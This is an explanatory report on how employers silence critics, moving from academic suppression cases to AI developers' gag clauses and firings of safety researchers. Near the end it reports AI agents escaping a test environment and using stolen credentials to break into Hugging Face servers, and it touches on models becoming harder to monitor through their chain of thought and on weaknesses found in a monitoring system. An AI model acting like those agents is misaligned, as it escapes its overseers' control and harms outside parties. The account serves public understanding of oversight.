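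McCrabb and colleagues found their trials through published papers, so they missed any study that a funder had completely blocked from publication. They also found no reports of pressure from industry funders, which is surprising given the findings of the protocol studies. This may be because they looked at few industry-funded trials, and at programmes to change behaviour rather than trials of new drugs. It may also be because a company with a contractual right to approve the manuscript seldom needs to ask for anything improper. The survey data can't show which explanation is right.

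They are somewhat reassured that their 18 per cent is similar to earlier results, including the 21 per cent in Australia and the 24 per cent of Canadian government scientists who said someone had asked them to exclude findings from reports. The agreement may be a coincidence, because they asked about a single trial, whereas the other two surveys covered about five years of work.

Estimates of how common suppression is can vary greatly with small changes in the question. *Interference in science* (Robertson, Chu and colleagues, 2023) describes a Canadian survey of 741 environmental researchers, almost all of whom reported some form of interference, a category that included restrictions on funding and on contact with the media. Nearly one in ten reported pressure to alter findings, according to CKPG Today's *Survey finds scientists feel interference in research has lessened but still occurs*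 (2023). Either figure is fair to report, but only the smaller one describes something close to what happened to Omar Shafey, the Florida epidemiologist whose department wanted his malathion report changed.

An older American survey raises a similar difficulty, because not all the delays it counted were suppression. The survey, published in 1997 by Blumenthal and colleagues, is often cited as evidence of commercial secrecy. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Secrecy and publication* reports that nearly 20 per cent of the 2,167 university scientists surveyed had delayed publication by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. Some wanted to slow the spread of undesired results. Others were waiting for a patent application or chose to hold results back to protect their lead over rivals.

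Surveys also record self-censorship that no employer has imposed. Ithaka S+R, a research organisation that studies higher education, asked American academics about state laws on "divisive concepts", many of which aim to curb discussion of race and gender. *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* (2026) found that 20 per cent of respondents had avoided certain research topics because of state laws and policies. In states with divisive concepts laws or similar ones, the figure was 29 per cent. Most of those who avoided topics presumably never received a warning, and a count of dismissals or lawsuits would miss this chilling effect.

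The surveys establish that interference extends beyond a few notorious companies and that governments are often responsible, but not how common it is. Relying on volunteers and asking broad questions push the figures up, while studies that were never published and respondents' fear of reprisals push them down, and nobody knows which errors are larger.

### How attackers try to limit outrage

Brian Martin argues that some attempts at silencing fail partly because people who see someone treated unfairly often become angry. *Breaking the siege* (Martin, 2012) lists five ways a powerful organisation can prevent this anger: covering up what it did, devaluing the target so that fewer people care, reinterpreting events in a better light, sending the matter through official procedures that look fair, and intimidating or bribing the people involved.

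Martin's main example is Clyde Manwell, a zoology professor at the University of Adelaide. In 1971 Manwell and his wife, Ann Baker, wrote to a newspaper criticising the state government's fruit fly spraying programme. His head of department, H. G. Andrewartha, complained to the vice-chancellor in a confidential letter rather than replying in the newspaper, which hid the attack from everyone else. A politician criticised Manwell in the state parliament, and a colleague on the university's governing council advised him to see a psychiatrist. Both actions made it easier to dismiss him as irresponsible or unwell.

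Andrewartha's first letter was entirely about the newspaper letter. In his second, he complained of errors in a book by Manwell and Baker and of unsuitable material in four lectures. The dispute was shifting from pesticides to competence. The council set up a closed commission of inquiry, and Manwell faced the threat of dismissal while it worked. He also received anonymous threats of violence.

Then the student newspaper revealed Andrewartha's letter. Hundreds of students and some staff attended a meeting and forced the commission to sit in public, and 30 academics from abroad wrote in Manwell's defence. The commission and the council decided that the allegations would not justify a penalty even if they were true. Manwell kept his post, but he lost honours students and research funding, and the head of department cancelled one of his courses. He also sued Andrewartha for libel, which Martin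 thinks was a mistake. The case was not resolved until 1975, and while it was before the court it discouraged public discussion and potential supporters waited for the court to deliver justice.

Exposing an attack on a dissenter can backfire on the attacker because it changes who judges the dispute. Few readers of a student newspaper could say whether the spraying was safe, but all of them could have an opinion about trying to dismiss a professor for a letter to the editor. Once the attempt was public, its secrecy looked like evidence of a bad motive. An attack can therefore draw attention to a criticism that most people would otherwise have ignored.

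The Manwell case fits Martin's theory well, but that fit may be weak evidence of suppression. Martin published work on suppression with Manwell and Baker, and his article is partly a guide for dissidents. An employer with an incompetent employee would also keep the complaint confidential, explain its reasons and hold an inquiry, so the five methods alone cannot identify suppression. The change in the charges against Manwell is better evidence, because it is harder to explain if lecturing standards were the problem all along.

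Martin says dramatic attacks like this one are rare. Subtle penalties, such as delayed approvals or a heavier teaching load, are more common and are hard to prove because they happen to everyone. His own contract at the Australian National University ended after a year in the 1970s. He says in an interview in House (2025), *Humanising Science and Medicine*, that he suspects this was because he was too outspoken, but that he could never have proved it. He has no way to publicise a case like that, so he cannot make it backfire.

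### Five predictions

The academic record suggests five patterns to look for at AI developers. Some have much better support than others.

1. Contracts silence people mostly by threat, and seldom by lawsuit. Boots and Apotex both delayed publication with legal warnings. A warning is cheap and private, while a lawsuit gives the criticism more publicity. The prediction would be wrong if AI developers regularly sued former staff for breaking these agreements, or took them to arbitration, a private alternative to court. It would also fail if staff with something to say routinely ignored the agreements, because a clause that nobody enforces and nobody obeys does not silence anyone. An absence of court cases is therefore only half the evidence. The other half has to come from people who say, or whose behaviour shows, that a contract held them back.

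2. Employers punish dissenters officially for something else. David Lewis, a scientist at the US Environmental Protection Agency, questioned the safety of spreading sewage sludge on land. As Delborne recounts, the agency denied him a promotion after applying ethics rules to the size of the print in a disclaimer. The Department of Labor found this discriminatory and unlawful. Merely finding another reason proves nothing, however. It should also have appeared only after the dissent, changed over time, or been one for which the employer did not punish others. Employers that openly dismissed people for criticising them would count against it, and so would records showing that they enforced the same rule against staff who had criticised nobody. A dismissal for leaking is harder to classify. If the leaked material was the criticism itself, the employer has more or less admitted that it punished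 the dissent, and the case should count against the prediction.

3. Control of data matters more than bans on opinion. Sponsors owned the data or could veto the paper in half of the older Danish trials, and Australian agencies used their control of health data to set terms for publication. The ecologists' survey gives some reason for doubt, because employers had forbidden comment in newspapers and broadcasts far more often than journal articles (40 per cent of respondents against 5 per cent). But it asked about communication and did not measure who could get data in the first place. The engineer with the unpublished second run illustrates why data might matter more: if her company released both runs, any outside specialist could make her argument for her. It would count against the prediction if outsiders had the evidence they needed and a misleading safety claim still survived because insiders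 could not comment on it. Critics who forced a correction using only public material would be evidence against it too.

4. Publicity reverses the rule but seldom restores the person. Toronto banned the kind of contract term that had caused Olivieri so much trouble, while Kern's job at Brown ended despite the attention. An organisation can drop an embarrassing rule in one announcement. To take back a critic, it may have to admit that its stated reason for punishing them was false, and then work with them again. The record already contains exceptions. Olivieri regained authority over her research, and Ignacio Chapela, a Berkeley ecologist who reported that genes from modified corn had spread into Mexican maize, eventually won tenure after the university had refused it. Delborne writes that Chapela's scientific reputation remains damaged, but other scientists had disputed his findings, so the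 refusal of tenure may not be to blame. "Restored" should therefore mean something that outsiders can check, such as a return to the same or an equivalent job with the same access to evidence. Several such returns would refute the second half of the prediction, and a developer that kept a widely criticised rule would be evidence against the first.

5. People with little job security stay silent most. More than 6,000 authors of papers in high-impact journals answered a survey by Nature Research Intelligence. Scientific American reports that early-career researchers felt most at the mercy of their institution's priorities, while those with strong publication records were more resilient. Feeling exposed is not the same as staying silent, though. Three-quarters of the ecologists had passed up a chance to contribute to public debate, and Driscoll and colleagues report no significant difference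 between workplaces, even though universities interfered least. University staff often kept quiet because they feared that the media would misrepresent them, which a permanent job does not prevent. Manwell was a professor, but famous dissenters may be senior simply because senior people run the studies. A fair test would compare people who knew about the same problem and differed in how much they could afford to lose. At an AI developer, where nobody has tenure, that might mean comparing staff with savings and other job offers against those whose wealth is still in company shares or whose visa depends on the job. If both groups spoke out equally often, the prediction would be wrong.

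## What did AI developers' contracts say, and how were they enforced?

Two disputes have made it possible to check whether contracts silence people mostly by threat, because they brought to light what the contracts said and what the companies did with them. The first, at OpenAI, became public in May 2024 and concerned a clause the company presented to people as they left. The second, at Google DeepMind, became public in autumn 2026 and concerned a clause British staff accepted when they joined.

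### OpenAI's exit papers

Kelsey Piper, who broke the OpenAI story in Vox, reported that the company's exit agreement barred former employees from criticising it for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging the agreement (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign the agreement or later broke it could lose vested equity "likely worth millions of dollars".

A leaked set of papers that OpenAI (2024) prepared for an employee who had resigned begins with a letter, mostly about routine matters such as final pay, key cards and health insurance. OpenAI paid its staff partly in units in a company called Aestas. In the letter, OpenAI told the employee that anyone with vested units had to sign a "release of claims agreement" within 60 days to keep them.

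A release of claims is a promise not to sue, and the letter did not mention that this one would also restrict what the employee could say. That restriction appears in the fourteenth of the release's 25 paragraphs. A forum post, *call for attorneys for openai employees and ex employees*, objected on legal grounds. It argued that staff had agreed in their employment contracts to sign a general release or lose their units, but that most people would not expect a general release to contain a lifetime ban on criticism. The post relied on press reports rather than the contracts, but the leaked letter supports it on this point.

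In paragraph 14, the employee promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party, "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The promise also covered statements about the company's officers, directors, employees, investors and lawyers. It had no exception for true statements, and it lasted for life because it had no end date. OpenAI did not promise to refrain from disparaging the employee.

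Suppose the engineer who distrusts the 98 per cent figure had worked at OpenAI, signed this release and then published her criticism. The words "reasonably calculated" would give her some room to argue that she wanted to inform readers, not to harm OpenAI's reputation. But she would have to persuade a private arbitrator in San Francisco and pay half the cost of the arbitration. If she lost, she would normally owe OpenAI's legal fees too.

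Paragraph 12 would stop her from mentioning the unpublished second run. It required the employee to keep the company's "proprietary information" secret indefinitely, and defined this to include trade secrets, data, policies, staffing, practices and even "philosophies". Only the chief operating officer could give permission to disclose any of it.

OpenAI's release still let employees give information to state and federal agencies and take part in their investigations, although employees gave up any money from OpenAI that might result. It also preserved their rights under American labour law to act together with colleagues, and let them speak about sexual harassment. It had no similar exception for warning the public about a dangerous model.

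The employee also had to keep the terms of the release secret "now and forever". She could tell her lawyer, accountant, tax adviser and immediate family, but she would be liable if any of them told someone else. The wording covers the agreement's terms and the settlement amount but does not expressly cover the agreement's existence, so it is slightly weaker than Piper's description. In practice the difference is small, because either version would keep her from explaining her silence. If she later advised a government on AI policy, her colleagues might take her lack of criticism for approval, and she could not correct them.

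By signing, the employee also gave up all legal claims against OpenAI for anything it had done up to then, except those that the law does not let people give up. The waiver covered claims of wrongful dismissal, discrimination, defamation, whistleblowing and retaliation, as well as any claims she did not yet know she had. An engineer who believed that her managers had demoted her for complaining about a test would lose the chance to prove it in court, where the company might have had to produce its internal messages.

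In exchange, OpenAI let the employee keep the units she had already earned. The release lists no other payment. If OpenAI later established that she had broken the agreement, it could recover the units, damages and its legal costs, and seek a court order to stop her from speaking.

OpenAI also gave people little time to think. The letter allowed 60 days to sign a release, but the release itself was void unless the employee signed it within seven days. An employee who missed that deadline would presumably have had to ask for another copy. By signing, she confirmed that she was not under duress and had not relied on any assurance outside the document, so she would have found it hard to hold OpenAI to a manager's promise that it would never use the clause against anyone.

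### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says he had nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake. The paper uses his case to argue for a stronger whistleblower law, but its figure is consistent with Piper's "millions". Any figure is an estimate, because OpenAI's units did not trade on a stock exchange.

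The papers left a departing employee with these options:

| Option | Vested equity, on paper | Freedom to criticise OpenAI | Freedom to sue over past treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign and stay silent | Keeps it | None | Very little |
| Sign, then criticise anyway | Keeps it unless OpenAI establishes a breach | None, so speaking breaks the agreement | Very little |
| Refuse to sign | Loses it | Yes, without revealing confidential information | Yes |

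On paper, refusing to sign was the worst choice financially, even for someone who intended to speak out. Those who refused would lose their equity without OpenAI having to prove anything, while someone who signed and then criticised the company would lose it only if OpenAI proved a breach. Refusing made sense mainly for someone who wanted to criticise the company openly without breaking a promise, or to keep the right to sue.

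The expected cost of refusing depended on how likely OpenAI was to carry out its threat. With $2 million at stake, a 10 per cent chance of losing the equity is an expected loss of $200,000, and a 50 per cent chance is $1 million. These averages understate the problem for anyone whose savings are mostly in the company, because they would lose either nothing or nearly everything.

Kokotajlo also had little information about how likely OpenAI was to cancel his units. The letter made the loss sound certain. Former colleagues who had signed could not discuss the terms with him, and OpenAI said only after Piper's story that it had never cancelled anyone's units. The secrecy clause therefore made the threat more effective by hiding that OpenAI had not been carrying it out.

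Kokotajlo kept his equity. Sayidali and colleagues write that the company "backed down in the face of media coverage", while OpenAI says it had never taken vested equity from anyone, including people who refused to sign. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. If OpenAI's is, Kokotajlo was never in much danger of losing his equity, and the company had been threatening people with a penalty it did not impose. But if publicity made the difference, anyone who had refused quietly a year earlier might have done worse.

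According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, the leaked documents show that most departing employees gave in and signed. The threat was greatest for long-serving staff, who were also likely to know the most about the company.

### What OpenAI's leaders knew, and what they changed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised within days of Piper's first report, saying he "did not know this was happening" and should have. Vox then obtained more documents. According to Gizmodo's summary, Altman, the strategy chief Jason Kwon and the former head of personnel Diane Yoon had reportedly signed provisions that let the company take back equity. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had reportedly signed the agreement that restricted what people could say.

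The exit papers described above fit part of this account, because Altman's name is on neither document. The letter has Yoon's and Kwon's names on it, and the release has a space for Lightcap's signature. Altman's reported signature on the equity provisions is harder to reconcile with his account, but chief executives sign many papers that lawyers have drafted, and a signature shows only that he had the chance to know. Kwon has less of an excuse, because he was OpenAI's general counsel, its chief lawyer, when he put his name to a letter with one sentence stating that people had to sign a release to keep their units.

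On 23 May 2024, six days after Piper's report, OpenAI wrote to its former employees. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company told them that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. It promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and to release most former staff from the clauses they had signed. Kwon apologised for the distress the company had caused, and a spokesperson told Gizmodo that OpenAI was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now".

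In a statement to CNBC that Quartz quotes, OpenAI said it would release former employees from their non-disparagement obligations "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. The standard release agreement was not mutual, so people with mutual clauses had presumably negotiated them individually. Senior staff and people who left after a dispute are the most likely to have negotiated one, and they may also have had the most to say about the company.

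OpenAI had a reason to treat people with mutual non-disparagement clauses differently. They had received a promise from the company in return for their silence, and might not want to lose it. But OpenAI could have released them from their promise while keeping its own. Neither Bloomberg nor Quartz reports how many people the exception affected.

Outsiders could not easily tell who was free to speak. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post written soon afterwards, noted that hundreds of former employees had been under the ban but few had publicly confirmed their release. The post borrowed the idea of a "warrant canary", a notice in which an internet company declares that it has never received a secret order for its users' data. If the company receives such an order, it removes the notice, so readers can infer what happened without the company breaking the law. Similarly, former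 employees could state publicly that no non-disparagement clause bound them, while those still bound could say nothing. Silence would be weak evidence, though, because many people who are free to speak never announce it.

OpenAI's promises also left its confidentiality agreements in place. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Sayidali and colleagues quote its complaint that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". After her release, the engineer in the running example could therefore publish her criticism but not the results of the second run.

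### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Google DeepMind's clause received little public attention until Sofia Liguori defied it. Liguori joined its London office as a research engineer in May 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. Her dispute with Google was about its military and government contracts, not a safety claim. Biddle (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that this set her apart from the researchers who had resigned over fears that AI might turn against humanity. Her case is still relevant because the clause covered criticism of every kind.

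Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, gives the fullest account of what happened before Liguori left. Liguori objected to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to Israeli public bodies. Google has said this work is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads". When Liguori returned from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues about Nimbus and asked to discuss it at a team meeting. A senior manager refused. She then posted news articles about the project in internal channels. She says the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a policy against aggressive language.

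This account comes mostly from Liguori, and an employer may reasonably moderate its internal channels. But Google later pointed to those channels as a way for staff to raise concerns. Liguori had tried for months to raise hers inside the company. She and more than 600 colleagues had also petitioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, not to enter a partnership with the Pentagon. Google signed the contract in April 2026. She stopped working the next day, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October.

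Liguori then criticised Google in a series of interviews. According to Radar Digital, she told the BBC that her contract in principle barred her from criticising the company for life and that she had decided to disregard it. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that she also made the contract public. She told Breese that she had always been prepared for Google to dismiss her, but that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". Google's parent company, Alphabet, was worth around $3.5 trillion.

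Kokotajlo could refuse to sign because OpenAI presented its clause when he was leaving, but Liguori had accepted hers when she joined, more than three years before she resigned. By her own account, she knew nothing about Project Nimbus at the time. To speak out, she had to break a contract already in force. However, none of the accounts of the Google dispute mentions a threat to vested equity. To punish her, Google would probably have had to sue, which would have drawn publicity.

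Liguori's resignation led other British staff to check their contracts, where they found similar clauses, though International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) attributes the checks to two resignations over military work that October, not hers alone. Many staff seem to have either missed the clause when they signed or forgotten it. If so, it cannot have restrained them much until then. The publicity may have made some more cautious at first, since they now knew what they had promised.

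The Washington Post reported on the dispute on 3 November. According to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), the Post had reviewed one contract and interviewed two current employees, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. This establishes that the clause existed, especially as Liguori had shared hers, but not how widely Google used it. Steinhorn puts the London staff at about 1,200, and Google has not disclosed how many of them are under the lifetime restriction.

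Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, repeats one participant's argument to the Post that the technology is changing fast and that hearing from staff is "often" the only way the public learns of possible harms. Another worry was that people would censor themselves even where a court might not uphold the clause. British law protects some disclosures in the public interest, but an employee would have to work out in advance whether hers qualified.

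In response, a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised Google after leaving. A spokesperson also told the Post that Google had recently changed its contracts for new recruits. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that Google removed the agreement from new contracts altogether, but Radar Digital and International Business Times UK report that it removed only the part that continued after employment ended. The narrower account is probably right, because the two reports that give it are more specific and agree with each other.

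If so, the effect depends on when someone joined and whether they have left:

- Former employees remain under the clause on paper, but have Google's word that it will not enforce it.
- Current employees with old contracts cannot criticise Google publicly while they work there. After they leave, they will have to rely on the same assurance.
- New recruits face the same restriction while they are employed, but are free of it once they leave.

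Google's response therefore did not help employees who wanted to criticise the company publicly and keep their jobs. Many employers expect this much loyalty, and the protest was mainly about what happens after people leave. But an engineer who resigns loses access to the test results, so her criticism will gradually go out of date.

Staff wanted Google to remove the wording from the old contracts too, because an executive's assurance left them unsure what they could safely say. The contract lasts for life, and the executive could leave or change his mind. One employee said of the clause, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." But an unenforceable clause isn't necessarily meant to intimidate, since companies often leave old terms in contracts through inertia, and Google may have copied a standard form. Still, once staff had complained and Google had said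 it would not enforce the clause against staff who left, inertia was a poor reason to keep it.

By 1 December, Google was considering amending the old contracts retroactively, according to Steinhorn, who credits Liguori's campaign. Steinhorn writes in support of the office's union drive and does not quote Google on this point, so it is unclear how firm the plan was. The staff also had unusual bargaining power, because they were about to vote on forming a union and many of them would have been hard to replace.

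Liguori told Steinhorn that she had found no other leading AI developer with such a restrictive clause. That may be true of contracts in 2026, but OpenAI's 2024 clause also had no time limit, came with a promise of secrecy, and put the employee's vested equity at risk. Liguori also argued that "criticism is not disparagement". Some people use "disparagement" only for unfair attacks, but whether that would have protected her depends on how her contract used the word and how a court read it.

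### Threats without known lawsuits

Neither OpenAI nor Google is publicly known to have sued a former employee for breaking these clauses, and OpenAI is not known to have taken anyone's vested equity. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. But OpenAI's denial that it took equity is fairly credible, because it released most of its former staff from the non-disparagement clauses at the same time. Any of them who had lost a large sum would have been free to contradict the company and would have had a strong reason to do so.

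Google's record is harder to judge. The company told staff that it did not apply the clause to people who had left, but few former employees may have tested this. Liguori did so very publicly, and there is no report that Google took action against her in the six weeks after she resigned. But she had become well known by then, which would have made suing her unattractive, so her experience is only a rough guide to how Google would treat a critic who attracted little attention.

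Private disputes may also have gone unnoticed. OpenAI's release sent disputes to arbitration and required employees to keep its terms secret. A lawyer's letter warning a former employee to stop talking would leave even less of a public record, especially if the employee complied. People bound by mutual non-disparagement clauses with OpenAI may still be unable to describe what happened to them.

Apotex threatened Nancy Olivieri only after she found a problem with its drug. OpenAI included its threat in the standard exit papers it gave departing employees, whether or not they had objected to anything. This probably made OpenAI's practice harder to detect. Investigators could later quote the voicemail and letters Olivieri had received, but an OpenAI employee who read the exit papers and decided to keep quiet had no evidence that the company had treated her differently from anyone else.

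In an interview for Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'* (2026), Liguori drew a lesson from her own case for colleagues still afraid to speak, distinguishing between "our perception of the boundaries and the real boundaries". So far, she has been right about her own risk. But she learned where the real boundary was only by speaking out, and Kokotajlo learned that OpenAI would not take his equity only after he had refused to sign.

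## What has happened to AI employees who publicly questioned safety?

Kokotajlo and Liguori both chose to leave before defying their employers' terms. Employees who stay are easier to punish because the employer can dismiss them. OpenAI has dismissed at least five people who had raised concerns about safety or security, and each time it said the dismissal was for something else. Google has faced similar accusations over Timnit Gebru and Satrajit Chatterjee, whose disputes with the company began over research papers. Yet in September 2026 staff at OpenAI and Anthropic warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, and most of them are not known to have suffered for it.

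### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. He wrote a memo warning that OpenAI needed to do more to stop spies, especially Chinese ones, from stealing its algorithmic secrets and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). After a major security incident, he sent the memo to the board.

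OpenAI fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024. The Decoder reported that the company accused both of leaking confidential information, but that it was unclear what information.

Aschenbrenner later gave his side on a podcast, which the blogger thezvi summarised in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner said the personnel department gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board, and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. He said that before firing him, the company questioned him about his views on safety, his team's "loyalty", and what he had done in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Aschenbrenner had declined to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign.

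By his account, the alleged leak was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier, after removing the confidential parts. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than people) in 2027 or 2028, but he says his team's public mission already included that timetable. OpenAI also complained that he could not remember whom he had sent the document to, and that he had discussed AI policy with a think tank and a friend. He says such conversations were normal at the company and that several dozen former colleagues confirmed this.

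He also says OpenAI told him that the security memo was the reason this was "a firing and not a warning". If that is accurate, OpenAI punished him more harshly because he had written to the board, even if it also had a genuine complaint about the planning document. Sending a memo to the board is not a leak, since the board's job is to supervise the company. The order of events also supports him, because OpenAI warned him about the memo before accusing him of leaking.

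All of this comes from Aschenbrenner, and OpenAI disputes the central point. In July 2024 its spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois told The New York Times that the concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation". She said the company disagreed with many of his claims, including his description of its security. A written record of what OpenAI told him when it fired him could settle this. Comparing his case with Izmailov's might also help, but too little is public about Izmailov's dismissal. If OpenAI fired Izmailov over a similar document and he had never complained to the board, its rule against leaking would look more genuine.

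Aschenbrenner was just short of his "cliff", the date on which an employee's first block of equity vests, and had nearly $1 million at stake. OpenAI offered him the equity if he signed its exit documents, but he refused. Signing would probably have prevented him from telling this story. He was not yet entitled to the equity, unlike Kokotajlo, who had risked losing pay he had already earned.

### A safety executive and a plan for AI erotica

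In early 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited by KFGO, an American radio station. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called this "absolutely false".

This fits the pattern in academia of an employer giving a reason unrelated to the dissent, but it would also fit ordinary misconduct. It would help to know whether the colleague complained before or after she opposed the launch, who investigated, and how OpenAI handled similar complaints against people who had not objected to its products. Employers have good reasons to keep such details confidential, including the complainant's privacy. The public evidence therefore cannot settle this case, and probably never will unless it goes to court.

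KFGO describes two other OpenAI employees who voiced alarm in the same week. A researcher who had resigned over the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT wrote in a New York Times essay that she saw "a potential for manipulating users". An engineer posted about being able to "finally feel the existential threat" of AI and alluded to widespread job losses. KFGO mentions no penalty for either. The researcher had already left, so OpenAI could not have fired her, but the engineer's post is an early example of a public warning that the company seems to have tolerated.

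### Jacob Coxon and the warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 in a post that soon had more than 115 million views. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and accused both of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. Coxon also thought private companies should not decide on their own whether to build self-improving AI, and said he was leaving the industry.

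Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months, and staff equity there doesn't begin to vest until six. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Giving up that equity makes it harder to dismiss the warning as marketing. He still had equity in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI too, so that equity gave him a reason to keep quiet.

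No one has reported that Anthropic took his equity as punishment. Anyone who left after four months would have lost it, whatever they said when leaving. His loss shows that leaving for reasons of conscience can be expensive, but it is not evidence of retaliation.

Coxon also did not disclose a specific failure. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would have to "cut corners" in future. He described "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which he thought people used to justify pressing ahead.

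Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend), publicly wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He said Anthropic was trying its best, but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. His criticism was more specific than Coxon's, and he still worked at Anthropic and was responsible for much of the work in question.

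Neither Mills nor Stanciuc reports a reply from Anthropic's top management. A month later the company sent Logan Graham, who runs the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, to a New York City Council hearing where Coxon was due to testify. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to attend after the council speaker's office warned that it could subpoena them, so Graham's presence is weak evidence that Anthropic welcomed the discussion.

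OpenAI staff were speaking just as freely. On 10 September Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher there, posted that he thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. The next day his colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and very happy to be allowed to say so. A third colleague, Jasmine Wang, responded to Coxon's resignation by warning of the danger of speeding towards AI that repeatedly improves itself. OpenAI had fired all three by the time the Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) collected these posts three weeks later.

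Many more employees took a public position together. After their dismissal, Korbak, Wang and Balesni released a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, in which they write that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Wang had coined the term "pacing". The number comes only from their letter, and they had an interest in showing that many colleagues shared their concerns, but anyone with access to the list of signatories could easily correct it. Nobody has reported that OpenAI punished people for signing.

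Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, had offered an explanation for this tolerance in 2024, when he criticised the open letter in which Kokotajlo and others asked for a right to warn the public. He argued that staff at AI developers had always been free to talk about the risk of catastrophe, with their leaders' support, as long as they respected "just one red line" by not sharing confidential information. thezvi, who quotes the reply, doubted that this was the only limit. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously, which suggests that they doubted it too.

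Another possibility is that general warnings do a company little harm. If the engineer in the running example says that AI might kill everyone, her managers may agree, but if she says that the 98 per cent figure is misleading, she is challenging a specific safety claim that customers and regulators may be relying on. In Brian Martin's account, suppression starts when someone does something that a powerful group sees as a threat, and a personal estimate of extinction risk may not be threatening enough. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is a partial counterexample, because it bears directly on whether his employer can achieve its stated aim.

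Signing in a large group also gives employees some protection. A company that fired 394 employees for signing a petition would lose a great deal of expertise and would have trouble denying the reason. It could still hold back promotions or leave signatories out of important meetings, and outsiders would be unlikely to hear about it. These signatories are not known to have been penalised, but some may have been.

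### The work of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

The people who were later dismissed had done more than post warnings. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August.

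Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI for the investigation, and Balesni also worked on it. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

All three had long been interested in whether people can monitor an AI model by reading its chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. If a model writes that it intends to cheat, a monitor may catch it before it does. In 2025 the three co-wrote a paper arguing that this method was useful but fragile. Korbak and colleagues write that models are becoming harder to monitor, and that Korbak had been investigating why this was happening in OpenAI's Astra models. Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable.

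Their work depended on sharing information with outsiders, whose findings were sometimes unwelcome. In a separate project that summer, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), METR reported vulnerabilities in the version it examined. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed those affecting the system in use, which METR had not checked. On 12 September Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

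### The dismissals and the letter of 8 October

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said that three people, whom it did not name, had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

Korbak says the head of safety told him in a meeting that OpenAI no longer trusted him. He says a security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports Korbak's claim that OpenAI gave its reason for firing him only orally. He says the reason was how he had communicated with METR.

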